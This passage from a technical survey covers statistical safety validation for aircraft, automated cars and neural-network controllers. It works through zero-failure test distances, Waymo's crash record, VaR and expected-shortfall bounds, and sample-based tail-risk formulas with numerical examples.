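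Engineers disagreed about what followed from these results, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recount in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Some cited them to defend certification by process alone, since nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate anyway. Others rejected the use of probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini answered that a dispute about which practices make software safer is a dispute about how often it fails, so it needs probabilities. They also criticised the industry for collecting little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible on emulators, but the main doubt then became whether the emulator and the program that judged its outputs were correct.

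The same difficulty arises outside aviation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

The FAA's best argument for its approach is the service record, which it considers acceptable after decades of use. The record supports the combination of backups, process and engineering judgement, but does not show that any particular program meets the 10⁻⁹ limit. It also comes mostly from software that people wrote to a specification.

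### What EASA asks of learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same severity classes as the FAA. Development assurance relies on engineers tracing each requirement down to the code, which they often cannot do when a component's behaviour comes from data. EASA has therefore developed a counterpart called "learning assurance". *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* describes learning assurance and a precise definition of the component's operating conditions as central to EASA's approach.

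In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects from developers. They must show how they selected and labelled their data, and that the data represent the declared operating domain. They must test whether the model performs well on cases not used in training and remains reliable when its inputs change. They must also link these results to the aircraft's safety assessment and monitor the system in service for changes in the data or a decline in performance.

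The paper gives no failure rate for a learned component. The limits for the whole aircraft still apply, so a manufacturer must explain how the aircraft can meet them with a component that has no demonstrated failure rate. An obvious solution is to add a conventional monitor that can overrule the component. The manufacturer then has to show that the monitor works when the component fails, which again raises the question of whether their failures are independent.

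Most of this is still guidance or proposals. EASA has applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI. These cover systems that learn from fixed sets of data and defer reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA published draft technical guidance that added reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August (EASA (2026)).

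### The zero-failure distance for cars

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an automatic emergency braking system that may brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision.

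The carmaker first chooses a permitted rate. In the example, unintended braking may be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The carmaker estimates the collision rate by dividing the number of collisions in a year by the distance all vehicles drove, and may then apply a safety factor to make the limit stricter. The standard also accepts other justifications for the rate, such as matching the safety of a comparable established system or reducing risk as far as reasonably possible.

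The next step is to assume that failures follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur one at a time, independently and at a constant average rate per mile. If the true rate is r, the probability of driving d miles without a failure is e^(−rd). A system that only just exceeds the permitted rate should have a probability of at most δ of passing, so the carmaker sets e^(−rd) equal to δ at the permitted rate and solves for d:

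required distance = −ln(δ) / permitted rate

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and −ln(δ) is about 3.0. A carmaker must therefore drive about three times the permitted average distance between failures, without a failure. If the benchmark were one rear-end collision per 2 million kilometres, the test would require about 6 million kilometres of driving without a rear-end collision.

The carmaker can decide in advance to allow some failures, but then it has to drive further. The multiplier rises from 3.0 to 4.7 if one failure is allowed, and to 6.3 if two are. The carmaker cannot start with a zero-failure test and extend it after a failure, because a second chance would make an unsafe system more likely to pass. It may have to modify the system and begin a new test, depending on how severe the failure could have been.

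One method of shortening the test uses the fact that unintended braking causes harm only if another vehicle is close behind, its driver cannot avoid the collision and the impact is severe enough. If only one unintended braking in 20 led to a collision, the permitted rate of unintended braking would be 20 times as high, and the required test distance would fall from 6 million kilometres to 300,000. However, the carmaker needs evidence for the one-in-20 figure, and the formula does not account for its uncertainty.

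A second method splits the failure into two steps: the system predicts a collision that isn't coming, then brakes. False predictions may be frequent enough to count quickly, and the carmaker can use recorded data to estimate the share that lead to braking. An upper bound on each step at 97.5% confidence gives a combined bound at 95%. The carmaker would have difficulty showing that data from an earlier generation of cars represent what the new system would encounter.

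Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the required test distance, including simulation and methods that extrapolate from near misses, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. They also point out an inconsistency in a draft standard for more automated cars. The draft suggests that a car which drives itself until it asks the driver to take over needs about as much road testing as one whose driver supervises it all the time, but applying the distance formula to the more automated car would require a test too long for anyone to complete.

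### RAND's calculation and Waymo's record

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, contains the best-known use of the formula, applying it to fatal accidents. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a company would have to drive 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

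Passing would also depend largely on luck for a car only somewhat safer than a human driver. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost that far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

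That is strong evidence about injuries, because injury crashes happen often enough to estimate their rate. Suppose human drivers would have had one injury crash per million miles, or 270 in total. An 82% reduction would leave about 49, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 76% to 87%.

The same mileage is much less informative about deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, the expected number of deaths over 270 million miles is about three, and at a rate 82% lower it is about 0.5. If nobody had died, the record would just miss the 95% standard. A single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles. The zero-failure formula alone does not determine whether to count a death in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. A regulator also cannot assume that deaths fall by the same proportion as injuries, since a car might avoid many low-speed collisions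 and still have a rare fault at high speed.

The comparison is weaker still because the human death rate covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo has driven mainly on city streets. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo has updated its software repeatedly over those miles. A regulator would need a rule for how much of the old record still counts after an update. If each major update restarted the count, no version would have come near 275 million miles, but if none did, a company could add a dangerous fault and still use every earlier mile as evidence of safety.

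### What vehicle rules require

The European Union comes closest to a numerical limit for automated cars. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. It gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. At 25 miles an hour, the American death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the European figure is nearly three times as strict. Demonstrating that rate with the zero-failure formula would take 30 million hours, or about 750 million miles at that speed. The regulation instead bases approval on audits, simulation, track tests and road tests.

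Drafts of a UN regulation on automated driving systems took a similar approach, with an audited safety case, physical tests and monitoring in service. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it sets no failure rate. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. Crash statistics for careful and competent drivers are not readily available, so someone will have to estimate their crash rate before applying the distance formula.

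In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which sets a maximum failure rate for automated driving. The federal regulator collects crash reports and can order recalls, while states such as California decide where driverless cars may operate. American regulation therefore relies more on crash reports and recalls after release than on statistical testing beforehand.

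### Severity classes compared with one ES limit

Aviation's severity classes set a lower maximum probability for more severe failures. A regulator could replace these maximums with a single ES limit, but some systems would meet one standard and not the other. The comparison here assigns a harm of 1 to a major failure, 100 to a hazardous one and 10,000 to a catastrophic one, so that each class's maximum permits the same average harm, 10⁻⁵ per hour. It also assumes that the aircraft has one failure condition in each class, and leaves aside the FAA's tolerances.

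An aircraft exactly at all three limits then has an average harm of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. At τ = 0.001, its failures are much rarer than the tail fraction, so its ES is that average divided by τ, or 0.03. A second aircraft has no major or hazardous failures but three catastrophic ones per billion hours, and its ES is also 0.03. Both aircraft would pass an ES limit of 0.03, but the second would fail the staircase.

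ES distinguishes the two aircraft only if the tail is far smaller. At τ = 10⁻⁸, the first aircraft has an ES of 1,090 and the second 3,000. The regulator would then be averaging over the worst hour in every 100 million, and that average is no easier to measure than a catastrophic failure rate.

The FAA's limits treat a failure that kills two people like one that kills 200, whereas an ES limit with deaths as the loss would count the second as 100 times as bad. The FAA also applies each limit to one failure condition at a time, so an aircraft with 200 catastrophic failure conditions could have twice the total risk of one with 100 and still meet every limit. A manufacturer might pass by describing one condition as two, much as the maker of two delivery robots could pass a VaR limit by submitting them separately. To guard against this, the FAA requires an assessment of failures and their combinations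 across the whole aircraft. An ES limit on the aircraft's total harm would automatically include the harm from every condition.

Neither approach greatly reduces the testing required. If n hours pass without a failure, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, but the tester must allow for every failure being catastrophic, so the ES could be as high as 3 × 10,000 / (nτ). Keeping the ES below 1,090 at τ = 10⁻⁸ takes about 2.8 billion failure-free hours, compared with 3 billion for the catastrophic step of the staircase. The looser limit of 0.03 at τ = 0.001 takes 1 billion hours, because it permits three times as many catastrophes. If the regulator sets no upper limit on the harm of one failure, a failure-free test gives no bound on ES.

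The staircase is therefore simpler and clearer for a regulator that wants a firm cap on catastrophes. ES is more useful when severity varies widely within the top class, or when one cause can produce many failures at once.

### Failures across a fleet

A fleet of automated cars can fail in that way. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to the same Fortune report. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

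Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at a confusing closure until someone intervenes, whereas human drivers make different mistakes and most see what the others are doing. The freeway incident therefore violates two assumptions behind the distance formula, that failures occur one at a time and that they are independent. In the experiments with multiple versions, even separately written programs failed together on hard inputs, and identical copies have less protection against this.

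Suppose failures come in independent batches of m cars. For a given failure rate per mile, batches are m times rarer than single failures would be, so a test is more likely to miss them and must cover m times the distance. With batches of five, RAND's 275 million miles would become almost 1.4 billion. A large fleet accumulates miles quickly, but many of those miles test the same software on the same roads on the same day.

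A failure rate per car also doesn't show how bad the worst day could be. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 fails on one day in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the fleet has one about every ten days and very rarely has more than two in a day. If they all come from one shared fault, the whole fleet fails together on one day in 10,000. Both cases have the same failure rate per car and the same average number of failures per day.

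ES distinguishes independent failures from the shared fault if the unit of exposure is a day of the whole fleet's operation. With the number of failed cars as the loss and τ = 0.001, ES is 2.2 for independent failures and 100 for the shared fault. VaR is 2 and 0 respectively, which wrongly ranks the shared fault as safer. This is a better reason for a regulator to use ES than the comparison with aviation's staircase, because neither a failure rate nor a limit on average harm would reveal the difference.

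With a shared fault, 1,000 cars provide one observation a day instead of 1,000. A regulator would wait 27 years on average to see the fault, so it would have to look for such faults in simulation or by studying what the cars have in common. The regulator can also limit the damage when one appears. California's order applied to Waymo's whole fleet but only on freeways, and a week later the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

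## Tail risk of two neural-network controllers, for a model racing car and an underwater vehicle

A count of failures treats a run that misses a wall by a centimetre the same as one that misses it by a metre. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) instead measured how much room each run had to spare, then calculated VaR and ES from the results. They used simulated runs of a model racing car and an underwater vehicle, each steered by a neural network, which is a program whose numerical settings come from training. The paper was an early attempt to apply risk measures to a network and the machine it steers as one system. The method needs only a record of each run, so the engineer does not have to analyse the network itself.

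### How a requirement becomes a margin

Suppose a car must always stay at least 0.3 metres from the wall. At each moment, the constraint function is the distance to the wall minus 0.3, and the safety margin of the run is the smallest value the function takes. If the successive distances are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 metres, the margin is 0.1 metres and the loss is −0.1. Any path that stays less than 0.1 metres from this one at every moment also meets the requirement.

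Many requirements involve deadlines or sequences. Engineers write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can have a time window. They calculate a formula's margin from the margins of its parts: "always" takes the smallest in its window, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

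The underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline with sonar. It may leave the permitted range of distances from the pipe but must return within a set time. The table below shows an invented run with an upper limit of 30 metres and one reading per second. Each window includes the current reading.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 28 | 31 | 34 | 29 | 27 | 26 |
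| 30 minus distance | 2 | −1 | −4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Largest value within 2 seconds | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Largest value within 1 second | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | |

With a deadline of two seconds, the margin is 1, the smallest number in the fourth row, so the run passes. It fails with a deadline of one second, where the margin is −1. Under a rule never to exceed 30 metres, the margin would be −4.

In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2023) apply the rules to a delivery robot that must reach two areas in order, each within a time limit, while avoiding two obstacles. One of six routes cuts through an obstacle and has a margin of −0.15. Another barely clears it, with a margin of 0.01, and the other four have margins of 0.25. When the obstacles' positions are uncertain, three of those four routes look equally safe by VaR at τ = 0.1. At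 τ = 0.025, one of the three still has a VaR of −0.25, but the VaR of the other two has risen to about −0.09.

### Sampling runs and bounding the tail

To compare controllers, the engineer runs each one many times with random starting points and noise, calculates the margins, and reverses their signs to get losses. The engineer then calculates upper confidence bounds on VaR and ES. A controller passes if its bound is negative, and the one with the lowest bound ranks first. Cleaveland and colleagues used τ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, so a controller can pass on VaR and still have a violation in one run in ten, far more than a transport regulator would accept.

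The ES bound also requires a maximum possible loss, which the engineer can impose by capping the losses. The published formula for this bound has τ and 1−τ swapped, so anyone who copied it would average the worst 90% of runs. The reported ES figures are all higher than the corresponding VaR figures, which suggests the calculations used the correct formula.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, later added VaR and ES to a general simulation tool. They draw one confidence band around the whole distribution of outcomes, so a single set of runs gives valid bounds for every τ at once. Engineers can therefore try several tail fractions without having to allow for the extra chances of error. In one benchmark, the tool's interval for the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes narrowed from 4.6 to 10.1 after 100 runs to 7.3 to 9.2 after 1,000 runs.

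### The racing car

The car is a tenth of full size and drives along a hallway with right-angled turns. A laser scanner measures distances along 21 rays, and the network turns the readings into steering commands. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six controllers by reinforcement learning, using two algorithms and two sizes of network. They then simulated a right turn 50,000 times for each controller with each of three scanner models:

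- The training scanner gives the true distances plus some noise.
- The dropped-ray scanner gives falsely long readings on five random rays throughout a run, as if they had bounced off a shiny surface.
- The generated scanner is another neural network, which learned from real scanner data to produce similar readings.

The table gives the bounds in centimetres. A positive number is a fail.

| Controller | VaR, training | ES, training | VaR, dropped rays | ES, dropped rays | VaR, generated | ES, generated |
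|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.1 | −8.0 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 | −5.9 | −4.4 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 3 | −3.7 | −3.0 | 16.5 | 20.1 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| 4 | −9.1 | −7.9 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 5 | −6.7 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| 6 | −5.0 | −4.4 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Every controller passed with the training scanner and failed with the other two, under both VaR and ES. The choice of simulator therefore mattered more than the choice of risk measure. Controller 1 was best with the training scanner, but with generated readings it was worst by VaR and second worst by ES.

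The choice of risk measure changed the ranking with dropped rays. Controller 4 was best by VaR, and controller 6 was best by ES. With generated readings, controller 6 was best by both measures, and controller 4 fell to fourth. The rankings with dropped rays predicted those with generated readings better under ES (rank correlation 0.94) than under VaR (0.6). When the team reduced τ, controller 4's ES with dropped rays became worse than that of several other controllers, so its weakness was already visible in its worst dropped-ray runs.

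Six controllers are too few to show that ES is generally the better predictor. Controller 4's lead on VaR was also only 0.4 centimetres, and a lower upper bound on risk does not prove that the risk itself is lower.

None of these runs used the physical car. To check the generated readings, the team compared the controllers' steering commands on those readings with their commands on real ones. The commands matched much more closely than with the other two scanner models, although controller 5 still steered quite differently on the two kinds of readings.

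### The underwater vehicle

The detailed physics simulator for the underwater vehicle was too slow for training, so Cleaveland and colleagues fitted a simpler model to its data and trained four controllers in that model. They named the controllers 10, 15, 30 and 50, after the safety range used in training each one. They tested each controller in 5,000 runs of the simple model and 300 of the detailed simulator, with three minutes of data per run.

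| Controller | VaR, simple model | VaR, detailed simulator | ES, simple model | ES, detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | −7.4 | −5.5 |

Controller 30 best shows what ES can add. In the detailed simulator it passes comfortably on VaR but fails on ES, because its worst runs go badly wrong. Neither measure revealed this problem in the simple model. There, controller 10 is the best on VaR, by 0.05, but controller 50 is the best on ES. In the detailed simulator, controller 50 is better on both measures.

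However, 300 runs are too few to support the passes. At these settings, the published VaR formula needs about 890 runs to give a finite bound. With 300 runs, the ES formula would put 71% of its weight on the largest loss that the engineer assumes is possible. Controllers 10 and 50 could have scored as low as they did only if that assumed loss was negative, which would mean assuming in advance that violations are impossible. The figures for the detailed simulator must therefore either be raw estimates or depend on an assumption that decides the result.

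### The risk verification gap

A real machine may behave worse than its model. Cleaveland and colleagues call the possible increase in risk the "risk verification gap", and they limit it by comparing paths. Suppose that the model and the real system start from the same point and face the same random events, and that their paths never differ by more than Δ. The real system's margin is then at most Δ smaller than the model's in every run, so

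ES(real) ≤ ES(model) + Δ

This follows from monotonicity and translation invariance, two of the four coherence properties, so it also holds for VaR.

Two mathematical properties can provide Δ without tests of the real system. The first is Lipschitz continuity, which means that a function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If the engineer knows this multiple for the machine, the sensor and the controller, any difference between the paths grows by at most a fixed factor at each step, and noise adds at most a fixed amount. With a factor of 1.05 and one millimetre of noise per step, the bound reaches 2.6 metres after 100 steps, so it is of little use for long runs.

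The second property, incremental stability, means that the difference between two paths under different disturbances stays below a limit that does not grow with time. If the factor in the example were 0.95, the difference would never exceed two centimetres. But this requires a proof that the controller keeps the system stable in this sense, which reinforcement learning does not provide. Both properties give a bound only if the real system follows the same equations as the model and differs only in its noise.

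Neither case study used these properties. The team instead estimated the differences from paired runs, 5,000 for each car controller and 300 for each underwater one. The largest difference in 300 runs is not a true maximum, since a larger one could still occur in up to 1% of runs at 95% confidence. A second theorem treats the difference as random and replaces Δ with the ES of the difference:

ES(real) ≤ ES(model) + ES(difference)

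This bound is tighter but still very loose. For car controller 6, going from dropped rays to generated readings raised the ES from 0.08 to 0.10 metres, whereas the bound was 1.63. For the underwater controllers, the bounds ranged from 13 to 43, so all four would have failed, including the two that passed when tested directly. The bound is loose partly because the difference between paths includes movement that doesn't affect safety. If one car is further along the hallway than the other, the difference is large even when both are equally far from the wall.

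The team also applied the second theorem to VaR, but the theorem requires subadditivity, which VaR lacks, as their appendix states. The model's losses and the differences between the paths could each have a probability below τ but a combined probability above it, just as the two delivery robots passed a VaR limit separately but failed it as a pair.

Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend the theorem to other performance scores but wrongly describe VaR as subadditive. Another theorem in the paper avoids this error by adding the probabilities. If the model's loss exceeds one level in at most 5% of runs, and the difference exceeds another level in at most 5%, then the real loss exceeds the sum of the two levels in at most 10%.

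Their own tests again show how loose the bound can be. They changed the control settings of a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above a minimum altitude. Both versions had an ES of −62.3, but the difference between their paths had an ES of 200.3, so the theorem could not exclude an ES of 138. (The paper's stated risk level would average the worst 99% of runs, which is probably a slip for the worst 1%.)

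Another objection, which Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge, is that measuring the difference requires runs of the real system, and those runs would give its ES directly. The random events must also be the same in both systems, which is possible with two simulators but may not be with a physical machine.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compare single steps instead of pairing whole runs. They give a physical robot a command and measure how far its next position is from the model's prediction. After N independent comparisons, they can say with confidence 1−(1−ε)^N that a new error has at least a 1−ε probability of being no larger than the largest one seen. They then add random errors of up to that size to the simulator and test the controller there. Controllers that passed then worked on a four-legged robot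 and small wheeled robots without further tuning.

This guarantee applies to one step, but a three-minute run at ten steps a second has 1,800. For a 95% chance that every step stays within the measured error, ε must be about 1 in 36,000, and establishing that with 95% confidence requires about 108,000 comparisons. The simulated errors also change at random from step to step, while a worn motor might push the robot the same way at every step.

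### Margins and harm

Even a perfect estimate of ES would measure distances, not injuries. Under the rule about staying 0.3 metres from the wall, every crash has a loss of 0.3 at any speed, because the distance cannot fall below zero. The loss is therefore least informative about crashes, the runs that matter most. Deadlines cause a similar problem. In the pipeline example with a one-second deadline, the vehicle returned a second late and had a margin of −1. A vehicle that drifted to 31 metres and never came back would have the same margin.

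Two teams can also choose different margins for the same requirement and reach opposite results. The controller in the earlier example passed with an ES of −0.35 because half a metre of spare room in nine of every ten tail runs outweighed a one-metre violation in the tenth. A second team might decide that spare room beyond 0.1 metres adds no safety and cap the margin there. The same runs then have an ES of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the controller fails. The VaR result would be the same for both teams, because a cap above zero does not change which runs break the requirement.

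Units matter too when a requirement combines different quantities, as in a spacecraft docking test by Qin and colleagues that limits both position and speed. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes each speed violation 3.6 times as large relative to the distances. If a regulator left these choices to manufacturers, they could pick a margin that their system passes, so the rule would have to specify the formula, the units and any cap.

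Lindemann and colleagues partly solve this by converting each margin into a penalty that rises with severity. The conversion can change which controller has the lower ES. Suppose one controller is 10 centimetres too close in all of its worst runs, while another is exactly at the limit in half of its own and 18 centimetres too close in the rest. The second has the lower ES, at 9 centimetres against 10, but if the penalty is the square of the violation, its ES is higher, at 162 against 100. VaR would rank the two controllers the same way before and after the conversion. A penalty based only on the margin still leaves out speed, and choosing how steeply it should rise requires injury data.

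The wording of the requirement can matter as much as the scale. In the driving simulator CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues tested four lane-keeping networks in 1,000 runs each. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of its planned path. One network had learned to imitate an expert controller, and another had learned a safety condition from the expert's runs. The second was better on average, but the imitator had the better VaR because the second network's results had a longer tail. When the team applied the same limit only after the first ten seconds, which could also be a sensible definition of keeping to the lane, the second network was better on every measure they reported.

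The ES bounds were no help in choosing between the networks. They ranged from 1.44 to 2.78, even though the team had capped every loss at 1.25. With only 1,000 runs, the formula added about 1.53 to each network's sample ES. The team left ES out of the rest of the study.

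## Bounding expected shortfall from a limited number of test runs

In the CARLA lane-keeping test, the ES bounds gave no information about the tail because they were higher than the largest loss the engineers had allowed for. This was partly due to the formula used. In *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022) at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) derive a simpler formula for ES and related measures such as entropic value-at-risk. It uses only the worst run and often gives much better bounds. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss distribution, but the engineer must know the largest possible loss.

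### From the worst run to a bound on the tail

Suppose an engineer makes N independent runs and the largest loss is M. For any small probability ε, the engineer can say with confidence 1−(1−ε)^N that a new run's loss exceeds M with probability at most ε. To see why, let q be the VaR at a tail fraction of ε, so that a run's loss exceeds q with probability at most ε. If M is at least q, a new loss also exceeds M with probability at most ε. M is below q only if all N losses were below q. Each loss is below q with probability at most 1−ε, so all N are below it with probability at most (1−ε)^N.

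This is the carmakers' zero-failure formula again, with "failure" now meaning a loss above M. At 95% confidence, ε is about 3/N.

The step to ES uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which ES is the smallest value of z + E[max(X − z, 0)]/τ over all z. Any particular z gives an upper bound, so the engineer can set z = M. A new run exceeds M with probability at most ε, and then by no more than ℓ − M, where ℓ is the largest possible loss. The average excess over M is therefore at most ε(ℓ − M), which gives

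ES ≤ M + (ε/τ)(ℓ − M)

If ε is τ or more, this is no better than the obvious bound, ℓ.

Akella and colleagues present the result as an optimisation over two variables, which they solve numerically. For ES the solution is always the formula above, or ℓ if ε is at least τ. Their proof has a small gap, because they bound the average for each z separately and then pick the best z after seeing the data. The direct derivation closes this gap because a single statement about M covers every z at once.

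The bound collapses to ℓ unless ε is below τ. To prevent this, they suggest keeping ε below one minus the confidence level, or 0.05 at 95% confidence, but that advice is unsafe to copy. With ε = 0.04 and τ = 0.025, an engineer who followed it would get only ℓ.

### How many runs the bound needs

Suppose the largest loss in 1,000 runs is 0.2 and the maximum possible loss is 1. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.003, so the bound on expected shortfall at τ = 0.025 is 0.2 + (0.003/0.025) × 0.8 = 0.296. At τ = 0.001, ε is larger than τ, so the bound equals the maximum possible loss of 1 and the runs give no useful limit.

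The bound can fall below ℓ only if N exceeds about 3/τ, which means 119 runs at τ = 0.025, about 3,000 at τ = 0.001, and three million at τ = 10⁻⁶.

No formula can avoid this requirement without further assumptions. Suppose a controller has the maximum loss with probability τ and a loss of M otherwise. Its ES is ℓ. The probability that all N runs have loss M is (1−τ)^N, which is above 5% whenever N is less than about 3/τ. A method that gave a bound below ℓ after so few runs, all with loss M, would be wrong about this controller more than 5% of the time. Fewer runs can be enough only with extra information, such as an assumption about the shape of the tail or a simulator designed to produce rare failures.

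Reaching 3/τ only makes the bound informative. To pass a particular limit, the engineer needs about

N = 3(ℓ − M) / (τ × (limit − M))

Controller A, which fails once in 1,000 trips with harm of 10, has a true ES of 10 at τ = 0.0005. Suppose the limit is 15, as in the earlier example, and no trip can do more harm than 200. A then needs about 228,000 trips to pass the test, although 3/τ is only 6,000. Controller B would have about 23 severe failures in that many trips, so it would almost certainly fail the test.

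The required number of runs rises again if a manufacturer tests several controllers and submits the one with the lowest bound. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, point out that the Caltech group and Cleaveland's team both compared controllers without correcting for this. If 20 controllers each have a 5% chance of an invalid bound, and the tests are independent, at least one bound is invalid 64% of the time. The lowest bound is also the most likely to be too low. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of an invalid bound by the number of controllers. With 20 controllers, this only doubles the requirement, from 3/τ to 6/τ runs per controller. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the need for a correction with a simulated robotic hand that had to handle an egg of uncertain mass and friction.

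### Three robots in simulation

Akella and colleagues tried their method on a simulation of the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. Three robots shared a 2 by 1.2 metre arena. A controller steered each robot towards its goal, and a filter changed the commands if the robots might collide. In each run, the robots had 30 seconds to reach their goals and had to stay at least 15 centimetres apart.

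If a run succeeded, its margin was the smallest distance between any two robots minus 15 centimetres. If it failed, the margin was negative, but the team never let it fall below −10 centimetres, so the largest possible loss was 10 centimetres. This limit makes the formula usable, but it also means that a robot that stops a metre from its goal counts no worse than one that stops 20 centimetres away. The printed formula for arrival also uses the robot nearest to its goal, so it would pass a run in which only one robot arrived, although the text requires all three to.

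The team chose τ = 0.1, 95% confidence and ε = 0.02, which requires 149 runs. The bound then simplifies to 0.8M + 0.02, which is negative only if M is below −0.025. To pass a limit of zero, the robots would therefore have to stay at least 17.5 centimetres apart in every run.

To check the method, the team repeated the whole test 50 times and compared each bound with an ES estimated from 20,000 further runs. All 50 bounds were above that estimate, so the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that the bound holds at least 94% of the time. This is about the strongest result possible with 50 repeats, and it is close to the 95% that the theorem guarantees.

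### Which conditions the runs represent

In the three-robot test, starting positions and goals were drawn uniformly from all permitted arrangements. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) had already explained in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* that, under uniform sampling, ε in the VaR version of the bound limits the volume of starting conditions that could lead to a loss above M, with each condition weighted by how often it does so. It does not limit how often such losses occur in use.

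A bound that holds for test starts can fail for the starts a robot makes in use. Suppose that a warehouse robot always fails when it starts from its charging dock, which takes up 1% of the floor, and that half of its working trips start there. A test of 149 starts drawn uniformly from the floor misses the dock 22% of the time. An engineer could then certify that at most 2% of starts lead to a worse loss than any in the test. That would be true of starts drawn uniformly from the floor, but the robot would still fail on half of its working trips.

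ES protects against wrong frequencies only up to a factor of 1/τ, which is ten at τ = 0.1. Trips from the dock are 50 times as common in use as in the test, which exceeds that limit.

In *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023) state the confidence formula for starting conditions drawn from any distribution, not just a uniform one, and the guarantee then applies to that distribution. They used it to test behaviours that ChatGPT had assembled from prepared movements, such as exploring a grid of 100 cells with 30 obstacles and three goals, but they drew the grids uniformly. Real buildings have corridors and doorways, which scattered obstacles seldom produce, so a high success rate on random grids may not carry over. A regulator could instead require the manufacturer to draw test conditions from the approved operating domain at their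 real frequencies, if those have been measured.

A simulator adds another source of error. Vincent and colleagues list two assumptions behind all such bounds: the simulator reproduces the real randomness exactly, and the runs are independent. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, show what happens when the first assumption fails. Suppose that the simulator never overstates the probability of staying at or below any given loss by more than η. The worst case consistent with this is that a share η of real runs have the maximum loss, so

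real ES ≤ (η/τ)ℓ + (1 − η/τ) × simulated ES at tail fraction τ − η

With η = 0.01, τ = 0.025, ℓ = 1 and a simulated ES of 0.2, the bound is 0.52. If η is as large as τ, the bound is simply ℓ, however many simulations the engineer runs. This method is therefore useless for a test at τ = 0.001 unless the simulator's probabilities are accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) combines simulator error with sampling error, and its bound also requires a maximum loss.

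### Using every run

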